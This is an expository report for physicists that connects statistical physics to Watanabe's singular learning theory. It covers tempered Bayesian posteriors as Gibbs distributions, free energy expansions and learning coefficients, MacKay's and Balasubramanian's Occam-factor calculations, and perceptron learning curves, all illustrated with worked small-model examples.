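# Statistical physics as a way into singular learning theory

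## Bayesian learning written as a Gibbs distribution

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since the late 1990s. Its proofs rely on algebraic geometry, especially results about singularities, the points where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp corner. Its theorems use the physics terms partition function, free energy, inverse temperature and phase transition. Since 2023, researchers in developmental interpretability, a branch of AI safety research, have used the theory to study how neural networks acquire internal structure during training.

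A physicist who wants to join that work will find conflicting advice about what to learn first. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, has hosted a stream run by the research group Timaeus. MATS's page for the stream, *Developmental Interpretability*, lists algebraic geometry and statistical physics as natural backgrounds but requires neither. It gives priority to people who can get machine-learning experiments running on their own. But Watanabe (2024) holds that deriving the free energy of a singular model requires an algebraic approach. Can a physicist start work in developmental interpretability from free energy and temperature, without algebraic geometry?

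### From Bayes' rule to Boltzmann weights

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of its d adjustable parameters. In a neural network, w is the list of all the weights. The likelihood is p(x|w) read as a function of w with the data held fixed. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters that encodes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. Given n independent data points X₁, …, X_n, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every point and normalises the result, which gives the posterior:

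posterior(w) = φ(w) · p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) / Z_n

The normalising constant Z_n is the integral of the numerator over all w. Statisticians call it the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the probability that the model, including its prior, assigns to the data, and Bayesians use it to compare models.

Taking a logarithm turns the product into a Boltzmann weight. Let L_n(w) be the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the data. This is the usual training loss for a network that outputs probabilities. The product of likelihoods is then exp(−nL_n(w)), and one extra factor β in the exponent gives the tempered posterior:

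p_β(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) / Z_n(β)

At β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, unchanged. At every β it is a Gibbs distribution, with the loss as energy.

The same object comes out of a variational principle. Wang, in the lecture notes *Inference and statistical physics*, starts from the axiom that a physical system settles into the distribution with the best balance of low energy and high entropy, where temperature sets the weight on entropy. He derives the Boltzmann distribution from that and gives the Bayesian posterior as one of his examples. With a prior in place of a uniform background, the entropy term becomes a Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two densities r and s this is D(r‖s) = ∫ r log(r/s), which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Among all distributions r over parameters, the tempered posterior minimises

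nβ · (average of L_n under r) + D(r‖φ),

and the minimum value is −log Z_n(β). The first term rewards fit and the second charges for moving away from the prior.

Let q be the true distribution of the data, and let the divergence K(w) = D(q‖p(·|w)) measure how far the model at w is from q. The average of L_n(w) over datasets drawn from q is K(w) plus the entropy of q, which does not depend on w. Up to this constant, K is therefore the energy without sampling noise, and the parameters that minimise K are the ground states.

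*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) has a table for physicists that includes most of this dictionary.

| Statistical physics | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| State | Parameter setting w |
| Energy | Loss L_n(w) |
| Energy without disorder | K(w), up to a constant |
| Quenched disorder | The training data |
| Density over states | Prior φ(w) |
| Gibbs distribution | Tempered posterior |
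| Partition function | Evidence Z_n |
| Free energy | F_n = −log Z_n |

Some of these entries can confuse a physicist. LaMont and Wiggins pair the prior with the "density of states", but the prior is a density over w. Physicists usually use the term for the number of states per unit of energy, which one gets from the prior by collecting all parameters with the same loss. Papers also scale the free energy differently. Watanabe uses −log Z_n, LaMont and Wiggins divide it by n, and many physics papers divide it by β. The size of the system is the number of degrees of freedom, d, which stays fixed as n grows, so a large dataset corresponds to a cold system rather than a large one.

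### Two temperatures

The exponent contains both n and β, and the literature is split over which of them to call the inverse temperature.

Balasubramanian (1996), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions*, chose the number of data points, n, as the inverse temperature, and LaMont and Wiggins follow him. With few data points many parameter settings remain plausible, much as a hot system visits many states, and with many data points the posterior contracts around the best ones. Under this choice, the average energy, which LaMont and Wiggins obtain by differentiating −log Z_n with respect to n, is the expected loss on a data point left out of the training set.

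Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, chose β, which the analyst can vary while keeping the dataset fixed. LaMont and Wiggins concede that β is convenient because it is continuous and increasing it leads from the Bayesian posterior at β = 1 to the single best-fitting parameter as β goes to infinity. They object that only β = 1 corresponds to Bayesian inference, and that the average energy defined through β is not the predictive loss.

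The two dials do the same thing only as long as one treats the data as noise-free. Balasubramanian splits the energy into the divergence K(w) and a remainder that depends on the particular data points and averages to zero. Without the remainder the weight is exp(−nβK(w)), and n and β enter only through their product. (He calls this step the quenched approximation. The word is a trap, because in the theory of disordered systems a quenched average keeps the noise and averages log Z over it.)

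A one-parameter example makes the difference concrete. Suppose n measurements come from a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance 1, and the prior is flat. The tempered posterior is a Gaussian centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/(nβ). The sample mean itself misses the true mean by a squared error of 1/n on average. A parameter drawn from the posterior therefore has an expected squared error of

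1/n + 1/(nβ).

With 100 measurements and β = 1, that is 0.02. Raising β to 10 reduces it to 0.011, whereas collecting 1,000 measurements at β = 1 reduces it to 0.002, although nβ is 1,000 in both cases. Cooling only narrows the posterior around the sample mean, wherever that lies, while new data also move the sample mean.

The example also shows that the two conventions agree at high temperature. The noise term is β times the thermal term, so it becomes negligible as β goes to zero, provided the dataset is large enough to keep nβ at a useful value. Physicists have relied on this limit for decades. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) studies a small two-layer network that learns from examples produced by another network of the same shape. In this limit, the model's training and generalization errors coincide, and the number of examples matters only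 through its product with β. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same limit to compare two kinds of artificial neuron. Ordinary Bayesian inference, at β = 1, is outside this limit because the two terms in the example are then equal.

Lowering the temperature too far can make generalization worse. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) works through the example of a linear map learned from noisy examples. As β rises, the training error falls steadily, but the generalization error begins to rise once the temperature of the learning algorithm drops below the level set by the noise in the data.

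Most current experiments on neural networks use one fixed dataset, so nβ can safely be treated as a single setting. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses it to control how local a measurement is. A large nβ keeps the sampler near the trained network, which lowers the bias but restricts movement and makes the estimate noisier. If nβ is too small, the sampler may move into a different basin of the loss.

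### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in each parameter. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, this matrix is also the matrix of second derivatives of K at the optimum.

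Two weights are enough for a singular network. Let the input x pass through a weight a and then a weight b, so that the network predicts y = abx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let x have mean 0 and variance 1. If the true relation is y = cx plus the same noise, then

K(a, b) = ½(ab − c)².

Only the product ab affects the predictions. The Fisher matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and its determinant is zero for every a and b.

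The shape of the set of optimal parameters depends on the true distribution. If c is not zero, the set is a hyperbola, ab = c. K is flat along the curve and quadratic across it, so this case is fairly easy to handle, and a physicist would treat the flat direction as a zero mode. If c = 0, then K = ½a²b² and the optimal set is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. At the origin every second derivative of K vanishes, so there is no quadratic approximation to use. From there, changing either a or b alone leaves the predictions the same, but changing both does not. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the podcast host Filan describes the degeneracy of neural networks in the same way. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, replies that symmetry is only a first approximation to what is going on. Rescaling symmetries, such as doubling a and halving b,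 are enough to make a network singular, but the theory is interesting because different regions of parameter space are degenerate in different ways.

### The free energy expansion

Watanabe's central theorem gives the free energy of a singular model for large n. At β = 1,

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here w₀ is a parameter that minimises K, and O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number that describes how fast the prior volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance on K tightens. A smaller λ means that such parameters are more plentiful. The multiplicity m is an integer from 1 to d that gives a logarithmic correction to that volume. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the classical penalty of ½ log n per parameter. Physicists can obtain that term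 from a Gaussian integral around the minimum.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2 for the loss a²b², so these values apply to the two-weight network with c = 0. With a million data points, a regular model with two parameters has a penalty of log n ≈ 13.8. The penalty is about 6.9 on the hyperbola, where λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and about 4.3 at the crossing. These figures omit the bounded remainder, so they show how the penalties scale and are not exact free energies. The gap of 9.5 between the regular model and the crossing multiplies the evidence by more than ten thousand, and a parameter count would miss it because both models have two parameters.

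Murfet gives Filan a rule of thumb for λ, which is to write K near the optimum as a sum of squares and take half the number of squares. The rule works for regular models and on the hyperbola. At the crossing, K has no squares to count and all its second derivatives are zero, so counting the nonzero ones would give 0 instead of the correct value, 1/2. This is the smallest example of Watanabe's point that a singular energy cannot be handled as a perturbation of a quadratic one.

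The theorem requires that the parameter set be bounded and closed, that the log-likelihood ratio be an analytic function of w, and that the mean of that ratio control its mean square near the optimum. The last condition holds if the model can represent the truth exactly or if the optimum is regular. If neither is true, as may well be the case for a language model trained on human text, the condition can fail.

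Levine notes that the expansion also holds when the integral for Z_n is restricted to a neighbourhood of one optimal parameter, with that neighbourhood's own λ. Among regions with equal loss, λ alone then determines relative posterior weight, and the most degenerate regions take a growing share of the posterior as data accumulate. The same coefficient determines prediction error, since the expected divergence between the truth and the Bayesian prediction is λ/n to leading order.

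Developmental interpretability applies this local coefficient to the training of real networks. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed studying how structure forms in a network step by step, whereas most interpretability research studies the network after training. They wanted to use λ to detect new internal mechanisms. If a mechanism changes the geometry of the loss around the network, λ should change even when the loss itself barely does. Murfet reports that language models of about three million parameters pass through four or five stages in training, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. Applying the theory to training is a conjecture, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge, because the theorem concerns a posterior and a training run is more like the path of one particle. As of September 2026, Levine still described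 the evidence as preliminary and mostly from small networks, although related estimators had identified tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model.

### What would count as a bypass

Whether physics can replace algebraic geometry depends on the task. In this report, a bypass is a way for a physicist to do part of this work without algebraic geometry. There are three separate tests of a bypass: whether it lets the physicist understand a statement, whether it lets them measure a quantity, and whether it lets them prove the statement or compute the quantity.

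A reader who understands a result can state it and explain why it has the form it has, with an argument they could reproduce at a blackboard. Knowing which terms in physics correspond to which terms in statistics is not enough. *A short 'derivation' of Watanabe's Free Energy Formula* aims at about this level of understanding. Its author calls it a proof sketch with "the thoroughness level of an experimental physics lecture".

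Measuring means getting a number from an actual network and knowing when to distrust it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the standard estimator of the local learning coefficient,

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) − L_n(ŵ)),

where ŵ is the trained network and the average runs over a Gibbs distribution tied to ŵ by a quadratic spring. To a physicist this is the mean excess energy divided by the temperature. For a quadratic loss in d dimensions, with the spring weak and ŵ at the minimum, equipartition makes it d/2. The sampler is a form of Langevin dynamics, and nobody has to resolve a singularity to run it. The claim that the number approximates λ when the loss is not quadratic comes from Watanabe, who proved a version of it for the whole posterior at β = 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that practitioners often choose other temperatures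 because the sampler behaves better there. A physicist who only measures is thus borrowing a theorem, and has to know how far the loan stretches.

The hardest test is to derive λ exactly for a given model or to prove the expansion itself. Levine describes the exact method, which resolves the singularities of K by a change of coordinates, as feasible for small models. Even for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply matrices, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* calls deriving theoretical values technically challenging and uses sampling instead.

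## Occam factors as a low-temperature expansion, 1990s

For a regular model, λ = d/2 follows from a Gaussian integral that physicists had worked out before Watanabe developed his theory. They drew on the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view of statistical mechanics from the 1950s. Jaynes interpreted the Boltzmann distribution as the least biased guess for someone who knows only a few averages, such as the mean energy. Under this interpretation, the partition function is a tool of inference that isn't limited to physical systems.

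In *Model comparison*, a chapter published posthumously in 2012, Jaynes also warns that no amount of new data can remove a false premise from a model that nobody questions. Scientists therefore have to compare models, and Bayes' rule automatically favors simple ones. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* finds this preference implicit in the work of Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist whose *Theory of Probability* appeared in 1939. It lists Jaynes and David MacKay among those who later made the preference explicit.

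### MacKay's Occam factor

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, set out the idea for people who worked on neural networks. If the posterior has a single sharp peak, the evidence is roughly the height of the peak times its width. With one parameter and a flat prior, this gives

evidence ≈ (best-fit likelihood) × (posterior width / prior width).

The Occam factor, a term MacKay takes from Stephen Gull, is the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width, or the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data. If the model is divided into submodels of equal width and only one remains plausible, the Occam factor is one over the number of submodels. A wide prior range and the need for a finely tuned parameter both lower a model's evidence.

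The penalty exists because the evidence is a probability distribution over possible datasets, so a model that could have fitted many datasets assigns less probability to each. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory adds a fixed integer to each number to get the next, and a rival theory uses a cubic formula. Both can reproduce the sequence exactly. If the starting number and the added integer may lie anywhere from −50 to 50, the first theory gives the sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic theory has three fractions as parameters, and under a similar prior it gives the sequence a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹². With equal prior probabilities for the two theories, the odds are about forty million to one in favour of the simpler one.

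The Gaussian example from the previous section shows how the Occam factor can outweigh a better fit. Suppose 100 measurements with variance 1 have a sample mean of 0.2. One model fixes the true mean at 0. A second model lets it lie anywhere between −5 and 5 with equal probability. The second model fits better, by a factor of exp(100 × 0.2²/2) ≈ 7.4. Its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a rectangle with the same height and area as this Gaussian has a width of √(2π) × 0.1 ≈ 0.25. The Occam factor is therefore 0.25/10 = 0.025. Multiplying the gain in fit by the Occam factor gives 0.19, so the data favour the fixed mean by about five to one, even though the sample mean is two standard errors from zero. At a sample mean of 0.3, the gain in fit rises to 90 and the data favour the free mean by a little over two to one.

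Widening the prior range from 10 to 100 cuts the Occam factor tenfold regardless of the data. LaMont and Wiggins point out that with an unbounded range, Bayes' rule rejects the larger model no matter how badly the smaller one fits.

With d parameters, the posterior width becomes a volume, (2π)^(d/2)/√(det A), where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at its peak. Error bars also require A, so MacKay considered the evidence no harder to compute than the fit. If relabelling the parameters produces several equivalent peaks, he multiplies the evidence by their number. He also expected the Gaussian approximation to improve as data accumulate. It does for regular models, but at a singular optimum the posterior does not become Gaussian however much data there is.

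MacKay thought about this calculation partly in physical terms. In remarks reproduced in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he describes learning as an enormous collapse of the accessible state space, with log-likelihoods as energies and logarithms of volume ratios as entropies.

### Counting distributions

A flat prior depends on how the model is parameterized. For a Gaussian with unknown spread, a prior that is flat in the standard deviation is not flat in the variance, and flat priors on these two parameters give different evidence for the same data. In *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, Balasubramanian wanted a prior that treats all distributions in the model as equally likely, regardless of parameterization, so he had to count distributions.

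He did so with Stein's lemma, a result from hypothesis testing. Suppose n data points come from one of two parameter settings, w or w′, and a statistician must decide which. If the statistician caps the probability of one kind of mistake, the smallest achievable probability of the other falls roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The two settings are therefore hard to tell apart when D is below κ/n, where the constant κ depends on the error rates one accepts.

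For w′ close to w, D is approximately ½ΔᵀJΔ, where Δ = w′ − w and J is the Fisher information matrix. The settings that n data points cannot separate from w thus fill an ellipsoid, with volume

(2πκ/n)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) √det J).

The volume law for regular models comes from this same ellipsoid. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* states the law as V(ε) ~ ε^(d/2), and here ε = κ/n.

Dividing the volume of a region of parameter space by the volume of one ellipsoid gives the number of distinguishable distributions in the region. For the Gaussian mean on a range of 10, with κ = ½, each "ellipsoid" is an interval of length 2/√n, so we can distinguish about 50 means with 100 measurements and about 500 with 10,000. MacKay's count of submodels in the same example, with 100 measurements, is 1/0.025, or 40. The two counts differ by a constant factor, and both grow as √n.

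The number of distinguishable distributions per unit of parameter volume is proportional to √det J. The factors of n and κ are the same everywhere, so they cancel when one normalises, leaving the prior

φ(w) = √det J(w) / V, where V = ∫ √det J(w) dw.

This is Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians already knew does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, Balasubramanian notes that many other priors share this property, so the property alone cannot justify choosing Jeffreys' prior. His counting argument gives a further reason to choose it. The proof covers parameter space with shrinking ellipsoids and assumes that J is non-singular everywhere.

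### The expansion term by term

With this prior the evidence is

Z_n = (1/V) ∫ √det J(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw,

a partition function at temperature 1/n. For large n, Balasubramanian expands it around the ground state, as a physicist would for a cold solid. He assumes a bounded parameter space with a single lowest minimum ŵ of L_n in its interior. Every other minimum must lie higher by at least some fixed amount b, so that its contribution is smaller by a factor of about exp(−bn).

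Near ŵ the loss has no linear term. Let H be its matrix of second derivatives there. The exponent is then −nL_n(ŵ) − (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), plus terms of third order and above. The decisive step is to measure distance from the minimum in units of the thermal width, by setting

u = √n (w − ŵ).

The quadratic term becomes ½uᵀHu, with no n left in it. A cubic term in the loss acquires a factor of 1/√n and a quartic term a factor of 1/n, so both fade as the system cools. The volume element supplies the remaining dependence on n, because dw = n^(−d/2) du. What is left is a Gaussian integral equal to (2π)^(d/2)/√det H. Taking minus the logarithm gives

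F_n = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − ½ log(det J/det H) − log((2π)^(d/2)/V) + O(1/n).

In the one-parameter example, J and H are both 1 and V is 10, so the penalty at n = 100 is 2.30 + 1.38 = 3.69. This is minus the logarithm of the Occam factor, 0.025.

The term nL_n(ŵ) measures fit and eventually dominates. The logarithmic term comes from thermal fluctuations around the minimum, which shrink as 1/√n in each direction, so each direction adds ½ log n. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen called the sum of these two terms stochastic complexity, the length of an efficient code for the data. Balasubramanian regards Rissanen's formula as a truncation of the full series and expects the remaining terms to give shorter codes when data are scarce.

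In the determinant ratio, a small det H means that a large region around ŵ fits the data well, and √det J converts the size of that region into a number of distinguishable distributions. The term therefore favours models in which many different distributions are close to the truth, a property Balasubramanian calls robustness. If the model contains the true distribution, H approaches J as data accumulate and the term disappears, so in the long run it matters only for wrong models. The term with V favours models that span few distributions in total.

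The corrections of order 1/√n are odd in u and integrate to zero. The corrections of order 1/n involve third and fourth derivatives of the loss and derivatives of J. One can organise them as diagrams, as in field theory. Balasubramanian suspected that these terms penalise curvature of the model, viewed as a surface in the space of distributions, but he could not write them in terms of the curvature tensor.

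### The razor, and what its average omits

The free energy still depends on the particular dataset. To obtain a quantity that depends only on the model and the truth, Balasubramanian applies his quenched approximation, which puts K in place of L_n. He calls the result the razor of the model:

R_n = (1/V) ∫ √det J(w) exp(−nK(w)) dw.

Computing it requires knowing the true distribution, but it predicts when a more accurate model should overtake a simpler one. Suppose the true mean in the Gaussian example is 0.2. The model with its mean fixed at 0 has K = 0.02, and the model with a free mean can reach K = 0. With only the fit and logarithm terms, the free-mean model wins once 0.02n exceeds ½ log n, at about 120 measurements. Including the constant 1.38 moves the crossover to about 200. Discarding the constant terms, as the usual asymptotic formulas do, can therefore cause a sizeable error in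 a small experiment.

Balasubramanian proves that each term in the expansion of the free energy converges in probability to the matching term for the razor, after subtracting the entropy of the truth. The proof assumes some regularity conditions, including that the best-fitting parameter converges to the minimum of K. However, by adapting a result of Clarke and Barron, he finds that the usual quenched average, the average of −log Z_n over datasets, is lower than −log R_n by d/2, again apart from the entropy of the truth.

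The gap comes from overfitting. The best-fitting parameter fits some of the noise in the data, so nL_n(ŵ) is on average ½ lower per parameter than nL_n at the minimum of K. The gap does not grow with n, so it does not change the (d/2) log n term, but it does not cancel between models of different sizes. For a model with 1,000 extra parameters, it lowers the free energy by a further 500 on average, while the extra logarithmic penalty at a million data points is about 6,900.

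### Valleys and crossings

The Gaussian integral requires every eigenvalue of H to be positive. If one is zero, 1/√det H is infinite. Balasubramanian assumes the Fisher matrix is positive definite at the minimum, but he treats degenerate minima as the most important difficulty for his expansion. He thinks they are especially likely when the true distribution lies outside the model. They are also common in neural networks when the true distribution lies inside the model, as with the hyperbola ab = c in the two-weight network.

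His remedy is the method of collective coordinates, which physicists use when a symmetry lets a solution move without changing its energy. One chooses new parameters so that some vary along the set of minima and the others vary away from it. The Gaussian integral covers only the directions away from the minima. The integral along the minima contributes their length or volume, weighted by the width of the valley at each point.

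Take K = (a² + b² − 1)², whose minima form the unit circle. In polar coordinates K = (r² − 1)², which is stiff in the radius r and independent of the angle. Let the prior be flat on a square of side 4 centred on the origin. The angle contributes 2π, and substituting s = r² turns the radial integral into a Gaussian, so that for large n

∫ φ exp(−nK) da db ≈ (π/16) ∫ exp(−n(s − 1)²) ds = (π/16) √(π/n).

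The negative logarithm of this is ½ log n + 1.06, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. A regular model with two parameters would have log n in place of ½ log n. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 adds 2.3 to the penalty for the circle and would add 4.6 for the regular model. The result also follows from MacKay's rule for equivalent peaks. Each two-dimensional peak has a volume of order 1/n, and about √n peaks of width 1/√n fit around the circle, which gives n^(−1/2). The same argument gives λ = (d − k)/2 for any smooth, bounded valley of dimension k with d − k stiff directions everywhere. A physicist can therefore prove this part of Watanabe's formula without algebraic geometry.

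Now let K = a²b², whose minima lie on the two coordinate axes. The method fails at the origin, where the axes cross. At any fixed nonzero a, the energy is quadratic in b, and the Gaussian integral over b gives √(π/n)/|a|. Integrating this along the valley then diverges at a = 0. The valley widens towards the crossing, where no stiff direction remains. A smooth change of coordinates can't fix this, because it can't turn a cross into a line near its centre.

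Vanishing second derivatives alone do not explain the failure. They also vanish at the origin for K = a⁴ + b⁴, yet measuring a and b in units of n^(−1/4) removes n from the exponent and leaves a finite integral, so λ = 1/2 again. For K = a²b², the same rescaling removes n from the exponent, but the remaining integral is infinite because the low-energy region extends indefinitely along both axes. This divergence produces the extra log log n in Watanabe's formula.

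For two crossing lines, one can cut off the divergent integral by hand, so *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) goes too far in calling algebraic geometry the only way to analyse such singularities when a model has more structure than the truth requires. But in larger models many surfaces of different dimensions may meet, and collective coordinates give no general rule for where to cut off the integral. Even factor analysis, a standard method that explains correlations among many measurements by a few hidden variables, falls outside the Gaussian approximation. In *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025), Drton, Gross and colleagues used algebraic methods to obtain exact formulas for the learning coefficients of factor analysis models.

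### Jeffreys' prior at a singular point

Balasubramanian's choice of the Jeffreys prior causes a separate problem. Its density is proportional to √det J, so it is zero wherever the Fisher determinant is zero. In the two-weight network the determinant is zero everywhere, so V is also zero and the prior does not exist.

A slightly less redundant network shows what happens when the prior does exist. Let y = a tanh(bx) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, which is a network with one hidden unit, and let the true output be noise alone. The minima are again the two axes, and near the origin K is approximately proportional to a²b². The Fisher determinant is now positive except on the axes, and √det J equals |a| times a function of b. At a fixed b other than zero, K is a constant c times a². A flat prior gives

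∫ exp(−nca²) da = √(π/(nc)),

while Jeffreys' prior inserts the factor |a| and gives

∫ |a| exp(−nca²) da = 1/(nc).

With Jeffreys' prior, the integral over b converges and the penalty is log n, the same as for a regular model with two parameters. This agrees with the general bound in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) that λ is at least d/2 for a singular model with Jeffreys' prior.

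This follows from the counting argument, because every point on the two axes describes the same distribution, and a prior that counts distributions does not weight them by the number of parameter settings that produce them. In singular learning theory, degenerate regions have low free energy because of these extra parameter settings. Studying this effect requires a prior that stays positive at the singularities, such as a Gaussian over the weights, and the constant terms in the free energy will depend on the prior chosen.

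## The physics of large networks and its different limit, from the late 1980s

The expansions of MacKay and Balasubramanian keep the number of parameters fixed as the amount of data grows. Most physicists who have met neural networks in their own field know a different calculation, in which the number of parameters and the amount of data both go to infinity. It grew out of the theory of spin glasses, magnets whose random interactions stay fixed (the "quenched disorder") while the spins fluctuate. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner applied that theory to learning. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) describes her as treating the weights as the spins and the training examples as the quenched disorder.

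Gardner's model was the perceptron, a single neuron with d weights that outputs the sign of w·x. Only the direction of w matters, so the possible weights form a sphere. Each labelled example rules out half of the sphere. The weights consistent with all n examples form the version space, and Gardner calculated its typical volume. If the labels are random, the volume vanishes once n exceeds about 2d, which limits how many random labels a perceptron can memorise. If a second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels, the teacher's weights are always in the version space. One can then ask how closely a student, a perceptron with other weights from the version space, resembles the teacher.

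For inputs with no preferred direction, a single number answers this. The overlap R is the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. The two disagree only on inputs that fall between their dividing planes, so the generalization error, the probability of misclassifying a new input, is

ε = arccos(R)/π.

A student at right angles to the teacher has ε = ½, no better than guessing.

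### Order parameters and jumps

R is an order parameter, a macroscopic quantity that summarises the state of a system with many degrees of freedom. Loureiro (2026), in *A Statistical Physics Perspective On the theory of Machine Learning*, a tutorial for physicists, introduces the idea with the Curie-Weiss magnet. It has d spins, each equal to +1 or −1 and each coupled equally to all the others. The order parameter is the average spin, M. About exp(dS(M)) configurations share a given M, where S is the entropy per spin, so without an external field

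probability of M ∝ exp(d[βM²/2 + S(M)]).

For large d, nearly all the probability is concentrated where the bracket is largest, and there M = tanh(βM). Up to β = 1, the only solution is M = 0. Above β = 1, two solutions move continuously away from zero, reaching ±0.86 at β = 1.5. An external field h adds βhM to the bracket and favours one of the two. When h changes sign, M jumps from one to the other.

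The jump is exact only for infinite d. With finitely many spins, the partition function is a finite sum of smooth positive terms, so every average varies smoothly. At β = 1.5 and h = 0.01, the odds in favour of the preferred state are about 13 to 1 for 100 spins and about e²⁵⁸ to 1 for 10,000. The switch between states therefore happens over a narrower range of h as the magnet grows.

In learning, the corresponding thermodynamic limit sends both the number of parameters d and the number of examples n to infinity with α = n/d fixed. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that both must grow because no useful bound on the error remains if the model grows while the sample stays the same size. Fixing the ratio makes it possible to study learning with, for example, half as many examples as parameters, or ten times as many.

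The right scale is sometimes n proportional to log d rather than to d. In one problem they study, a learner must find which of d yes-or-no variables a rule requires to be "yes", and the true rule requires none. Every random example is then positive and eliminates about half of the remaining candidate variables. The error falls from one to zero at about log₂ d examples, which is 20 for a million variables.

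### Counting the survivors

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a random process that converges to a Gibbs distribution over networks at temperature T. They used two approximations, the high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation, before treating the randomness of the training data exactly. The annealed approximation averages the partition function over datasets, rather than its logarithm. At zero temperature, this average is the expected number of networks that fit every training example, which can be calculated in a few lines.

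On the sphere, the volume of students with error ε is roughly sin(πε) to the power d. Each survives n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The logarithm of the product, per weight, is

log sin(πε) + α log(1 − ε).

For small ε this is log ε − αε plus a constant. It is largest at ε = 1/α, so the error falls smoothly as data accumulate.

Now restrict every weight to +1 or −1. If a fraction p of the student's weights differ from the teacher's, the overlap is 1 − 2p, and about exp(dH(p)) students have that overlap, with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The logarithm of the expected number of survivors, per weight, becomes

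H(p) + α log(1 − ε), with ε = arccos(1 − 2p)/π.

Close to the teacher, ε is about (2/π)√p, which is much larger than H(p). In a perceptron with 100 weights, a single wrong weight changes the answer on 6% of inputs. Students near the teacher are therefore few and easy to rule out, while those further away are numerous enough for some to remain. The last students to be ruled out have about 15% of their weights wrong and misclassify about a quarter of all inputs. At α = 1.448 the expression becomes negative for them too, leaving only the teacher.

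Haussler and colleagues turn this count into a rigorous bound on the error of any student that fits all the data. The bound falls slowly at first and then drops to zero at α = 1.448. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, prove a threshold of 1.44797 for inputs whose components are also +1 or −1. The expected number of wrong students that fit all the data grows exponentially with d below this threshold and shrinks towards zero above it.

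The jump comes from a competition between one perfect state with no entropy and many imperfect states with high entropy. With continuous weights, the perfect state merges with the imperfect ones, because there are always students slightly closer to the teacher. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* reports the same kind of jump at high temperature, where the free energy per weight is αε minus T times the entropy. Using the formulas above, that jump occurs at α/T ≈ 1.70.

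### The replica method

An expected number of survivors can be misleading, since a few unusual datasets with many survivors can dominate it. To describe a typical dataset one must average log Z, and this quenched average is much harder to calculate. The replica method starts from the identity

log Z = limit of (Zᵏ − 1)/k as k → 0.

For a whole number k, Zᵏ is the partition function of k copies of the student trained on the same data. Averaging over the data couples the copies, because an example that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. With Gaussian inputs, the coupling depends only on the overlaps between pairs of copies. The average is then an integral of exp(d × a function of the overlaps), and for large d one evaluates it at the stationary point, as for the magnet. The simplest assumption, replica symmetry, is that all pairs have the same overlap q. One then treats k as a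 continuous variable and lets it go to zero.

The last step has no general justification, and the order of the limits in k and d is also questionable. Even so, the method is reliable for the perceptron. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved its formula by a different route in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Their theorem covers models, including the perceptron, whose output depends on one weighted sum of random inputs, when the learner knows the prior and the noise distribution. It reduces an integral over d weights to an optimisation over two numbers, one of which is the overlap between a posterior sample and the truth.

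For continuous weights, the exact treatment keeps the 1/α law and corrects its coefficient. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, collect the results for large α:

| Learning rule | Generalization error |
|---|---|
| Gibbs: pick a random survivor | 0.625/α |
| Maximum margin: stay as far as possible from the nearest examples | 0.5005/α |
| Bayes: let all survivors vote | 0.442/α |

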